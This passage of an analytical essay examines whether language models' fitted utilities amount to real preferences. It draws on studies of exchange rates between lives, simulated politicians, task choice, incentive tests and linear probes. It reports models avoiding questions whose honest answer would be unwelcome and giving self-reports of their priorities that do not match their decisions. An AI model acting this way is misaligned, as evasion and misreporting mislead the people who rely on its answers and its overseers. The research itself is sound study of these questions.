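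Random pairs are a poor way to look for cases where harm and goodness predict different answers. If harm scores (reversed, so that less harm counts as higher) had a correlation of 0.9 with goodness, and both were roughly normal, the two scales would order 86% of pairs the same way. A researcher could then predict 86% of the answers from harm alone, even if harm played no part in how the model chose. The remaining 14%, about 18,000 pairs on a list of 500 items, are worth asking about because the two scales predict opposite answers.

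Mazeika and colleagues scored their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then correlated the scores with the fitted utilities. In larger models, outcomes that gave an AI more coercive power, the kind that depends on physical force, tended to have lower utilities. This result doesn't favour either account, since an outcome in which an AI seizes power by force is bad, harmful and widely disapproved of. The same procedure could help if independent raters scored the outcomes for harm and approval, and researchers then checked how much of the ranking those scores left unexplained.

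### One network, many politicians

A model can also produce orderly answers by playing a role. To map political values, Mazeika and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to simulate more than 30 political figures and party averages. They put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question and fitted utilities for each simulation.

The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress, had a correlation of 0.98. For Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13, the lowest in the comparison. If the utilities are roughly normal, the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez order 6% of pairs of options differently, and Sanders and Trump about 46%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%.

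The 0.98 correlation between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also shows that their rankings are steady, because random error lowers correlations. If r is the correlation between two sets of utilities without error, the measured correlation is r√(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of each set's variance that do not come from error. Since r cannot exceed 1, R₁R₂ must be at least 0.96, and so must R₁ and R₂ individually. The evidence for the other simulated politicians is indirect. On 150 policy proposals, a single left-right dimension accounted for 74% of the variation among the simulated politicians and the models plotted with them, which would be unlikely if half of the politicians had answered at random.

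So the same weights produce several orderly rankings, at least two of them nearly unrelated, when only the name in the prompt changes. If a ranking showed that the network has the corresponding values, Llama would have both Sanders's values and Trump's. It is more natural to attribute each ranking to the character named in the prompt. But then the ranking produced when the prompt names nobody may also belong to a character, the default assistant that developers train the model to play.

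A model that can answer as different people may still have values of its own, just as a political journalist could fill in the questionnaire as Trump and then as Sanders and still have her own politics. The model's default ranking may reflect those values. It is also the ranking most likely to matter in practice, because people mostly talk to the default assistant.

The reply works only if there is some reason to treat the default as special. Robustness to rewording does not provide one, because none of the robustness tests changed who was answering.

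Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, approaches conversation through the reasons people have for taking part in it. On that approach, what matters about a reply of "A" is why the model gives it. It might reply "A" because that outcome is better by its own lights, or because "A" is what the character would say. If the second account is right, the default ranking should change when the prompt redescribes the assistant, as it does when the prompt names a senator. If the network also has a utility that doesn't depend on the role, traces of it might appear in every role. The simulated Sanders and the simulated Trump would then depart from the real men's answers in the same direction. Nobody can find such traces by comparing simulations with each other, since a correlation of 0.13 could come from a shared utility or simply from outcomes both men would welcome. The comparison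 has to include real people's answers. (The network could also have one common scale that each character fills with different contents. Evidence about that has to come from the activations.)

### Stored answers

A good fit could also occur because the language model is retrieving memorized answers. Held-out accuracy does not rule this out, because the researcher withholds answers only from the fitting of the utilities. The language model may still have seen them in training.

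It is still implausible that a model simply recalls its answers from the training text. Mazeika and colleagues put together the 500 outcomes themselves, and the training text is very unlikely to have contained more than a few of the 124,750 comparisons. A researcher could make the test stricter by inventing outcomes with an unusual twist, such as a kayak with a hole in it or a horse that belongs to an angry neighbour. A model that relied on stored phrases would rank these about the same as an ordinary kayak or horse, whereas one that worked out the value of each outcome would rank them lower.

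However, a model can learn more from a set of answers than the answers themselves. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training it to imitate the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Six characters with profiles drawn from US census data voted on each question. The team trained the model on 10,196 questions about 373 outcomes and tested it on another 2,550. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% after.

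The average outcome appeared in about 55 of the training questions, enough to place it fairly well among the rest. Training on answers therefore gave the model something that extends to new pairs, possibly a scale. But the researchers assigned voters question by question, so the preferences the model reproduces are not those of any one person, real or simulated. A model can acquire an orderly ranking by learning to predict the votes of a group of voters whose members keep changing.

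### The exchange rate between lives

These alternatives matter most for the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, the exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. In both versions of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives at this rate. The February version has a similar chart for religion, with about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

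In a LessWrong comment on the paper, Olli Järviniemi cautioned against reading too much into the phrase. Someone who hears the claim without context will expect GPT-4o, for example, to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when asked for military advice, or to multiply Japanese lives by ten when comparing charities. Researchers could test this directly by putting the model in such situations and varying the nationalities. The survey derives the rate from choices between short descriptions. In the terms used here, the method supports claim 2, although the wording suggests claim 5.

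From most to least valued, the countries in the chart are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is very nearly the order of income per head, from poorest to richest. GPT-4o may therefore be ranking the outcomes by how needy the people sound, or by how much good aid usually does in each country, which charities have written a great deal about. That would still be a bias if it affected real decisions, but a different one from valuing an American's life less. Prompts that gave everyone the same income, or compared wealthy Nigerians with poor Americans, would help separate these explanations.

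### What counts as having a preference

Philosophers disagree about what a preference is, and *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs in the social sciences are only constructs that redescribe what people do. This view remains influential in economics through revealed preference theory, which derives preferences from choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are as real as the electrons and electromagnetic fields that physicists posit without seeing.

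A behaviourist can accept claim 2 and call the result a preference without examining the model's internals. But Mazeika and colleagues note that their method mainly collects stated preferences, which come from asking, rather than revealed preferences, which come from watching what someone chooses. A behaviourist who trusts only revealed preferences will want claim 5. A smaller problem is that nobody asked the model about 93% of the pairs. The 2012 version of Dietrich and List's paper helps here because it refers to behavioural *dispositions* instead of behaviour, and dispositions include the answers the model would give to those pairs.

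Dietrich and List defend mentalism, but they also reject the idea that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. A mentalist of this kind can believe in a utility without finding it in the activations, just as physicists accepted electrons because the theory that includes them explained so much. Her view does require that a real state produces the choices, which is close to claim 4. She does not need claim 3, because the state could be spread through the network in a form that no linear probe can read.

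Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) sets a stricter standard for the content of a preference. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, one that includes everything the person considers relevant to the choice. A scale of harm or approval would fail this standard, however well it predicted the answers, unless harm or approval was all that mattered to the model. Hausman also stresses that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The earlier cancer cure example shows why this matters for the survey.

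Interpretationists, as Lederman and Mahowald describe them, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a related test for when a pattern is real: there must be a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list.

GPT-4o's answers pass that test. Listing a verdict for each of the 124,750 pairs takes 124,750 bits, and specifying a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes log₂(500!), or about 3,770 bits. If the ranking is wrong about 8% of the pairs, scattered at random, the corrections take about 50,000 more bits. The ranking and corrections together then take 43% as many bits as the full list. If the errors all occur among pairs no more than 42 places apart, as with the hypothetical coin-flipping chooser described earlier, that share falls to about 19%.

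A short description is not enough to make the pattern a preference, because answers about city sizes would compress at least as well. An interpretationist has to check whether treating the ranking as a set of desires helps predict a wider range of the model's behaviour. She therefore needs claim 5 as well as claim 2, but does not need to examine the model's internals.

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) objects to any test based only on behaviour. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It converses as well as a person, but it only looks up replies, and Block denies that it is intelligent. A much smaller table could answer the whole preference survey. Storing one bit for each pair in each order would take about 31 kilobytes. Its answers could have no cycles and a perfect fit, even though the table contains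 no quantity for how good anything is.

Block's objection shows that very different processes can produce the same answers. If the process matters to whether something has a preference, answers alone cannot settle whether it has one. The objection doesn't depend on language models being lookup tables, which they are not. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, and even the sensible ones would be too many to store. An interpretationist may accept the objection for Block's machine and still say that, in anything that could actually exist, rich enough behaviour is a good sign of the right process.

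In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy key conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation.

Whether a utility-like quantity represents goodness or approval can depend on the theory of representation. On a simple informational theory, an inner state represents whatever it carries information about. A state that rises with goodness will usually rise with approval too, so the theory gives no way to choose between them. Teleosemantic theories appeal to a state's function, which for a language model might mean what training shaped the state to do. If training on human ratings shaped a state to track what raters approve of, then on that theory it represents approval, even if it looks like a utility in every survey.

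In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a reply of "A" doesn't report a preference or anything else. But the five claims could still be true, since none of them requires "A" to mean something. A researcher can still check whether the outputs are orderly and whether changing a quantity inside the model changes them.

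| View | What its holder needs before calling the ranking a preference |
|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Claim 2, and claim 5 if only conduct outside a questionnaire counts |
| Interpretationism | Claims 2 and 5 |
| Mentalism, as Dietrich and List defend it | A real state that produces the choices, close to claim 4 |
| Hausman's total evaluation | Such a state, covering everything relevant to the choice |
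| A test of both representation and disposition to act | Claims 3, 4 and 5 |

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural accounts. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. According to the reply, their hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If a behaviourist and a functionalist agree about every answer GPT-4o would give, to every prompt and in every role, but still disagree about whether it "really" prefers a horse to a kayak, no further survey will settle the matter, and they may only be using the word "prefer" differently.

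Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "preference". If the ranking belongs to the default assistant character, a prompt that assigns a different character may remove it. If the ranking is a forecast of public opinion, it should change when the model's estimate of what the public thinks changes. If the network uses a quantity that represents how good an outcome is, changing that quantity should change the model's choices, perhaps even in tasks that don't resemble a questionnaire.

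## Testing the ranking on other choices and on real work

The 92% held-out accuracy for GPT-4o comes from an easy test. Mazeika and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting, but the outcomes in those pairs also appeared in many others, and the questions had the same wording and forced choice. Good predictions here show that the fitted utilities summarise answers to one questionnaire. If the utilities measure something more general, they should also predict answers to other kinds of question, and eventually what the model does on real work.

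### Gambles over the same outcomes

A lottery gives each of several outcomes with some probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …

A chooser who follows expected utility theory picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1.2 for a horse, 0.2 for a kayak and −0.8 for a coffee mug. A lottery with a 70% chance of the horse and a 30% chance of the mug has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.6, so the chooser should take it over the kayak. If the chance of the horse drops to 50%, the expected utility falls to 0.2, the same as the kayak's.

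This test depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Utilities of 900, 2 and 1 would rank the three outcomes the same way, but would make even a 1% chance of the horse worth more than the kayak. In a Thurstonian fit, the spacing comes from how consistently the model picks one outcome over another, whereas in a lottery it comes from how much risk a chooser will accept. These can differ, because a person may always take the larger of two biscuits but hardly care which one she gets.

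Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to both ordinary outcomes and lotteries, then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. Some lotteries had stated probabilities. In others, the model had to judge the probabilities itself. For example, news that one party had won an election is a lottery over the candidates the party might have put forward. For both kinds of lottery, the gap between fitted and expected utility shrank as models became more capable.

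Part of this agreement is to be expected, because almost any sensible chooser will value a gamble on a horse or a mug somewhere between a horse and a mug. If a researcher spreads the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, a chooser who ignores them and values every two-outcome lottery halfway between its outcomes will miss the expected utility by an average of only a quarter of the distance between those outcomes. A model's errors have to be well below that to show much about how it handles probabilities. A model that was only estimating how good each outcome sounds could also take averages, just as it could estimate the expected population of a city drawn at random from Tokyo and Madrid. The lotteries therefore strengthen claim 2, because they show that the spacing of the utilities is meaningful, but they don't help to decide whether the ranking is a preference.

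The team also asked the models open-ended questions, with no lettered options. One might ask, for example, which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases. If there were five plausible answers, picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the utilities also predict answers in a format where a habit of answering "A" cannot affect the result. But the models were still only describing a choice, and a sizeable minority of their replies named something other than the top option.

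### Investments and a worthless third option

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* replaces the mixed list of outcomes with investments, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, a measure of risk. Twelve models chose between them, and the two economists who ran the study fitted a utility of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

to each model's choices, with returns and risks in per cent. This is a version of expected utility, since σ² + μ² is the expected square of the return. The number β measures how much the chooser dislikes risk. Take a safe investment with a return of 6% and a risk of 10%, and a bolder one with 10% and 30%. At β = 0.003, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, the safe one is worth 5.6 and the bold one 7.0. At β = 0.011, the estimate for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, they are worth 4.5 and −1.0, so the two models should choose differently.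 All twelve estimates were positive. In the seven open-weight models, whose logits the economists could read, this simple formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the gap between the two labels' logits.

Cycles were rare. The economists took triads in which a model chose a over b and b over c, and checked whether it also chose a over c. Several models did so in every triad. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7% of them, the lowest figure in the paper's table. (The paper's prose gives the minimum as 95.7%, which is another model's figure.) Random choices would pass this test half the time. Every model also favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

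The failures came when the economists added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. Such an option shouldn't affect the choice between the first two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Bradley–Terry model implies this property when extended to longer lists, because the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. The economists measured it with the index 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two options, so 1 means no change. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If a typical comparison matched these averages, the extra option would change Gemma's odds by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even choice into 94 to 6, and Llama's by only about 17%.

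That makes Gemma look like the least reliable of the models, but its logits also respond far more strongly to money. On the fitted scales, one more unit of V (roughly a percentage point of return) moves Gemma's log-odds by about 1.5 and Llama's by about 0.04. Dividing each model's shift by its own scale suggests that the worthless option disturbed Gemma's choice by the equivalent of about 1.8 points of return, and Llama's by about 4. On this rough measure, Gemma was the steadiest of the seven open-weight models. The paper's more general observation holds on either measure, which is that the order of two investments is fairly stable but the strength of the preference is not. Utilities fitted to pairs may therefore predict which of two options a model favours but mispredict how often it will pick that option from a longer list.

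The paper also proves that the last step of a language model is a random utility model with the logits as the utilities. Adding an independent random amount to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total gives exactly the probabilities from which the software draws, if the random amounts come from a particular skewed distribution (the Gumbel distribution, scaled by the temperature).

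But the identity holds for every token that any language model produces. After the words "Once upon a", the logit of "time" is very high, but nobody would conclude that the model values time. The logits also score *labels* within one prompt, and "A" gets a new score whenever the options change. The scores within a single prompt always form a ranking. The economists compare prompts to answer a separate question, whether an investment has the same worth in all of its comparisons. The proof therefore does not by itself establish claims 3 and 4, which concern a quantity that represents how good an option is, not the score of a letter.

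### Dollar values that do not add up

Money also allows a stricter test of spacing, because it has a fixed unit. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a person wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other gave two items and their prices, and asked how much the second price would have to rise or fall for the person to be indifferent between them.

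Suppose a model answers the first type of question with $400 for an early flight and $450 for a late one. If the tickets cost $300 and $380, the early flight leaves the person $100 better off and the late one $70. The late ticket would have to be $30 cheaper for the two flights to be equally good, so the model should answer the second question with −30. A single utility function in dollars can describe the model's judgments only if its answers to the two types of question agree in this way.

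None of the six models gave consistent answers. The team asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and sorted them into nine groups by type of item and by the person described. For five of the models, the answers in all nine groups were more inconsistent than chance could explain. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of only four groups, possibly because its answers were noisier, which makes inconsistency harder to detect. Even with the best-fitting dollar values, Qwen's typical error on hotels was 45% of the average price, compared with 19% to 36% for the other models. Errors on flights and apartments were much smaller, at 1.6% to 6.1% for all six models.

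The preferred offer was more stable than the amounts. Ford and colleagues compared 48 pairs of offers and counted a reversal when the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers. They found one to six reversals per model, or 2.1% to 12.5% of the pairs. A model can rank offers consistently even when the amounts it gives are inconsistent. For example, it might value A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. These answers rank the offers without a cycle, but no set of dollar values fits all three.

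The model made these judgments on behalf of a described person, so they don't test its own preferences. People's answers about what they would pay also change with the framing of the question, and the team did not put the same questions to people for comparison. Still, anyone who turns fitted utilities into amounts, as with the ten American lives to one Japanese life, needs evidence that the amounts stay similar when the question is asked another way, because a stable order doesn't show that they do.

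### Asking a model what it wants

People's stated preferences often differ from their revealed ones. The two are harder to separate in a language model, because its answer to "which would you choose?" is both a report and a choice. One way to separate them is to infer the model's priorities from a long series of decisions and then ask it what its priorities are.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical cases in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* For each case, a model estimated the probability that the patient had an illness. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then looked for the losses from a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions. They assumed that the model minimises expected loss, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility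 if utility is the negative of loss.

For example, suppose the model assigns illness a probability of 20%, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the loss for a deferral were 1 instead, the model should diagnose the illness.

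The inferred costs matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. This comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, because the team had fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time, which any very low deferral cost would match. Even so, the costs that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported matched only 24% of its decisions, and choosing at random among the three actions would match a third.

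Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. Adding the true probability of illness to the prompt also changed the implied costs, although how bad it is to miss an illness doesn't depend on how likely the illness is. The decisions under each prompt were fairly orderly, but a small change to the prompt produced a different orderly set. So a utility function fitted under one prompt may not predict decisions well under another.

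In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options such as drugs, policies and pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, graded low, medium or high. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and these weights predicted 80.4% of choices on problems not used to estimate them. When they asked the model which attribute had mattered most, its answer matched the one the weights indicated in about 61% of cases.

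The models' reported reasons may be somewhat more accurate than that figure suggests. Freedman and Toni define the most important attribute as the one that best supports the *predicted* choice. When the prediction is wrong, a sensible reason for the model's actual choice cannot match that attribute. If the reported reason failed to match in every such case, it matched in about 76% of the cases where the prediction was right. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, when the researchers included one. Still, asking a model to describe its priorities is no substitute for observing further choices.

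### Choosing a task and doing it

A model does not receive the items it picks in a questionnaire. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started work.

In the first of three experiments, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the second, the model chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a public question-and-answer website. The third used GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, without telling the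 models before they chose.

For tasks with the same output length, models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference grew with capability. They preferred explaining a concept to making ethical judgments or recommending products, and technical and scientific work to real estate. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect the researchers put at 310 Elo points. With everything else equal, a gap of that size means models choose the other question about 86% of the time.

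The preference that Wang and colleagues call leisure comes closest to supporting claim 5. They first let the models write whatever they liked, and another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". They then used a language-model pipeline to write 20 questions meant to elicit this kind of text, and mixed them with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the 20 new questions to all other categories. The models' inclination toward contemplative writing thus appears in forced choices as well as when they write freely.

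But the models may have preferred the leisure questions for their writing rather than their subject. A language model wrote those questions and members of the public wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Rewriting the Quora questions in an equally polished style would show how much of the preference depends on the subject. What models did in their free time also varied more when they had a web browser and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

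It is hard to know how much doing the chosen task affects a model. A person who agrees to convert 160 temperatures loses part of an afternoon and gets bored, but nobody knows whether the conversions are any burden to a language model, which has no memory of them in the next conversation. The experiment does establish that the choice determines what the model does next. This is a limited kind of conduct, since the model chooses only when asked, but it is closer to claim 5 than any choice between a kayak and a horse.

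Wang and colleagues also checked whether more capable models have fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. In the experiment with questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Because the options appeared in random order, position bias could account for some of the cycles. The team therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was strong enough to decide at least 76% of otherwise even choices. For the 14 models that remained, the correlation was −0.60. When calculated from the models' ranks alone, it weakened from −0.65 for all the models to −0.43 for these 14, a correlation that could easily be due to chance.

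In the experiment with work assignments, leaving out the strongly biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, with 13 models and a p-value of 0.42. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35. Removing weak models also narrows the range of capability, which tends to weaken a correlation even if the underlying link is the same. So the evidence for a link between capability and fewer cycles is modest for questions and inconclusive for work assignments.

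The researchers consider the unfiltered results more representative because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. They are right about the answers a user will get, but the filtered results are the ones to use when judging whether *values* become more coherent with capability, because a habit of picking the first option isn't a value.

### Working for a preferred outcome

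A model's preferences might influence which task it selects, and also how well it works when something it apparently prefers depends on the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests the second possibility with the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out answers on average. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry that could win funding for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one that could win funding for an outcome in the bottom third.

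A panel of three other language models then picked the better entry without knowing which outcome had been at stake. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, took the majority verdict and left out ties. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the entries with the preferred outcome at stake should have won clearly more than half of the remaining comparisons. They won 51.2%. Several other changes to the prompt had much larger effects:

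| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of wins (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome at stake | Low-utility outcome at stake | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| A plea to make the greatest effort | The same prompt without the plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" (etc.) | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome at stake | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

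The researchers also examined the 28 combinations of model and task separately. The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of them, but the preferred outcome did so in none. In further checks on mathematics, science and programming problems with objective answers, they again found no reliable advantage from the preferred outcome.

The panel declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes. The entry with the preferred outcome at stake won about 24% of all comparisons and lost about 22%. Even at the upper end of the interval, the difference would be only about three percentage points. An effect of that size might matter to someone studying how models work, but it would hardly matter to someone using a model to get work done.

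When the researchers sorted the untied comparisons into ten groups by the size of the utility gap, the group with the largest gaps had the highest share of wins, 57.3%. That would be nearly three standard errors above 50% if the comparisons were independent, but they share models, tasks and outcomes. The share did not rise steadily across the other groups, and the overall trend was close to flat. The top group's result may be a fluke. Repeating the test with only the most extreme pairs would settle the question and take little compute.

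### What the null result counts against

An obvious objection is that the model doesn't treat the sponsor as real. A prompt can promise anything, and nothing in this one shows that the funding exists. The prompt also tells the model to focus solely on the topic of the essay, which might lead it to ignore the prize.

Expected utility theory gives a way to assess this reply. Let q be the probability that the promise is true, Δp the amount by which extra effort raises the chance of winning, ΔU the gain in utility from the outcome and c the cost of the effort. The extra effort is worthwhile if

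q × Δp × ΔU > c.

With q at 1%, Δp at 10 percentage points and ΔU at 2, the left side is 0.002. If the model isn't averse to effort, that is enough to favor more effort, as is any q above zero. Disbelief can therefore explain the null result only if it is total or if the model is averse to effort. A model might be averse to longer or more elaborate writing, but the reply would then need separate evidence of that aversion.

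The models did not simply ignore what success would fund, since their entries got worse when the cause was harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. A trained reluctance to assist with harm would explain this drop in quality without the fitted utilities, and the researchers had picked the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. The drop could also be read as support for represented utilities, since models presumably rank harmful outcomes very low. However, the bottom of the models' policy rankings included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, and larger utility gaps did not reliably predict more wins for policies or for any other type of outcome.

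A second reply is that the models were already doing their best, so no incentive could improve the work. This is unlikely, because the same models wrote better entries when the prompt pleaded for effort. Those entries easily beat the plain ones, while entries written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the plain ones. Lack of time to think about the promise doesn't explain the result either, at least on the essays, where turning on reasoning made no difference.

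A better version of this reply is that a plea for effort may work by telling the model what kind of text to write. The plea made incident reports about 66 words longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges tended to favour both changes. Telling the model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the writing, although this offered no reward and asked for no effort. If a model writes whatever the prompt seems to call for, it may have been doing its best at an ordinary essay without the plea and at a prize-winning essay with it. The improvement would then show that better essays were possible and that the judges could recognise them, but not that the model adjusts its effort to the stakes.

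That would still leave claim 5 without support about effort, because the preferred outcome made no difference, whatever the reason. It would not affect claims 3 and 4. A network could calculate how good each outcome is and use the result whenever a prompt asks it to choose between two of them, without the result influencing its prose. Similarly, the man in the canteen may pick soup because he likes it, but keep his spreadsheets no tidier when his employer promises him soup.

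The null result also does not rule out claim 5 for other kinds of behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes the closest earlier study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama and colleagues (2026), as finding that models' donation advice and refusal patterns followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Together with the task choices in Wang and colleagues, this suggests that preferences from a questionnaire carry over best when the model again has to select or recommend something, and that effort may be a poor measure of them.

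For the same reason, the null result offers limited reassurance about safety. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that preferences which look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern", since they don't motivate models the way desires motivate animals. But a model that values some nationalities above others could do harm through its advice alone, even if it wrote equally well no matter who benefited. The researchers tested seven models, but left out the most capable ones available at the time because of the cost.

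A fairer test of effort would use a reward that the model doesn't have to take on trust. A researcher could first find out which tasks a model prefers, as Wang and colleagues did, and then promise it a preferred task next in the same conversation if its current work is good, and a disliked one if it isn't. After the researcher had kept this promise for a few rounds, the model would have evidence in the conversation that the reward was real. If the reward still didn't affect the quality of the work, disbelief would no longer be a plausible explanation.

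## Looking for the utility inside the model

Models wrote no better when an outcome they preferred was at stake, but they may still calculate each outcome's utility, or how good it is, when they choose. Their answers alone cannot show whether they do, because other quantities could produce the same ranking. Researchers who can record a model's activations can look for the utility there, change it, and see whether the choices change.

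### Training a probe

A researcher starts with fitted utilities, for example 1.2 for a horse, 0.2 for a kayak and −0.8 for a coffee mug. She gives the model one description at a time, with nothing to compare it with, and records the activations at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the text. Each outcome now has a list of activations x and a fitted utility μ. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b. Its prediction is

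w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 2) for the horse, (0.6, 1) for the kayak and (0, 2) for the mug. Weights of (1, −0.4) and b = 0 give 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 for the horse, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the kayak and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for the mug.

This perfect fit means nothing, because two weights and a constant can reproduce almost any three utilities. Real probes have the same problem on a larger scale. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token at each layer, so a probe trained on 4,000 items could match their utilities exactly even if someone had assigned them at random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. In ridge regression, the computer finds the weights that minimise

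Σ (μ − w·x − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher trains the probe on one set of items, uses another set to choose α and the layer, and scores the probe on a third. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and the fitted utilities. If both are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.87 means that they put about 84% of pairs in the same order.

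### Probes on single outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from single outcomes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's Thurstonian utility. They then checked how well these predictions accounted for the model's pairwise answers. Accuracy rose with layer depth and model size, and in larger models it approached the accuracy of the ordinary fitted utilities. They call this "direct evidence of utility representations".

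Such a result could have a less interesting explanation. The probes learned from the same preference data as the fitted utilities. If the test pairs again contained outcomes from the training pairs, a probe could succeed by matching each outcome's activations to its utility, much as two weights and a constant match three utilities. A large model has several thousand activations per layer, more than enough to match 500 outcomes. Larger models also tend to have wider layers, so this matching would improve with size too. Testing the probes on outcomes left out of training entirely would rule out this explanation.

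A probe that works on new outcomes may still depend on something that only correlates with utility. To check, a researcher can shuffle the utilities among the items and retrain the probe. If it still scores well, the method is flawed. The researcher can also try to predict the utilities from a description of each item, without using the model's activations.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used both controls to study how models handle conflicting instructions, such as a developer's request for one data format and a user's request for plain text. They trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best probe reached 97% accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 50%. After shuffling, accuracy fell to about 50%. However, a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions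 and which side gave which instruction reached 80%, so only the probe's accuracy above 80% is evidence of an internal signal.

### Changing the activations

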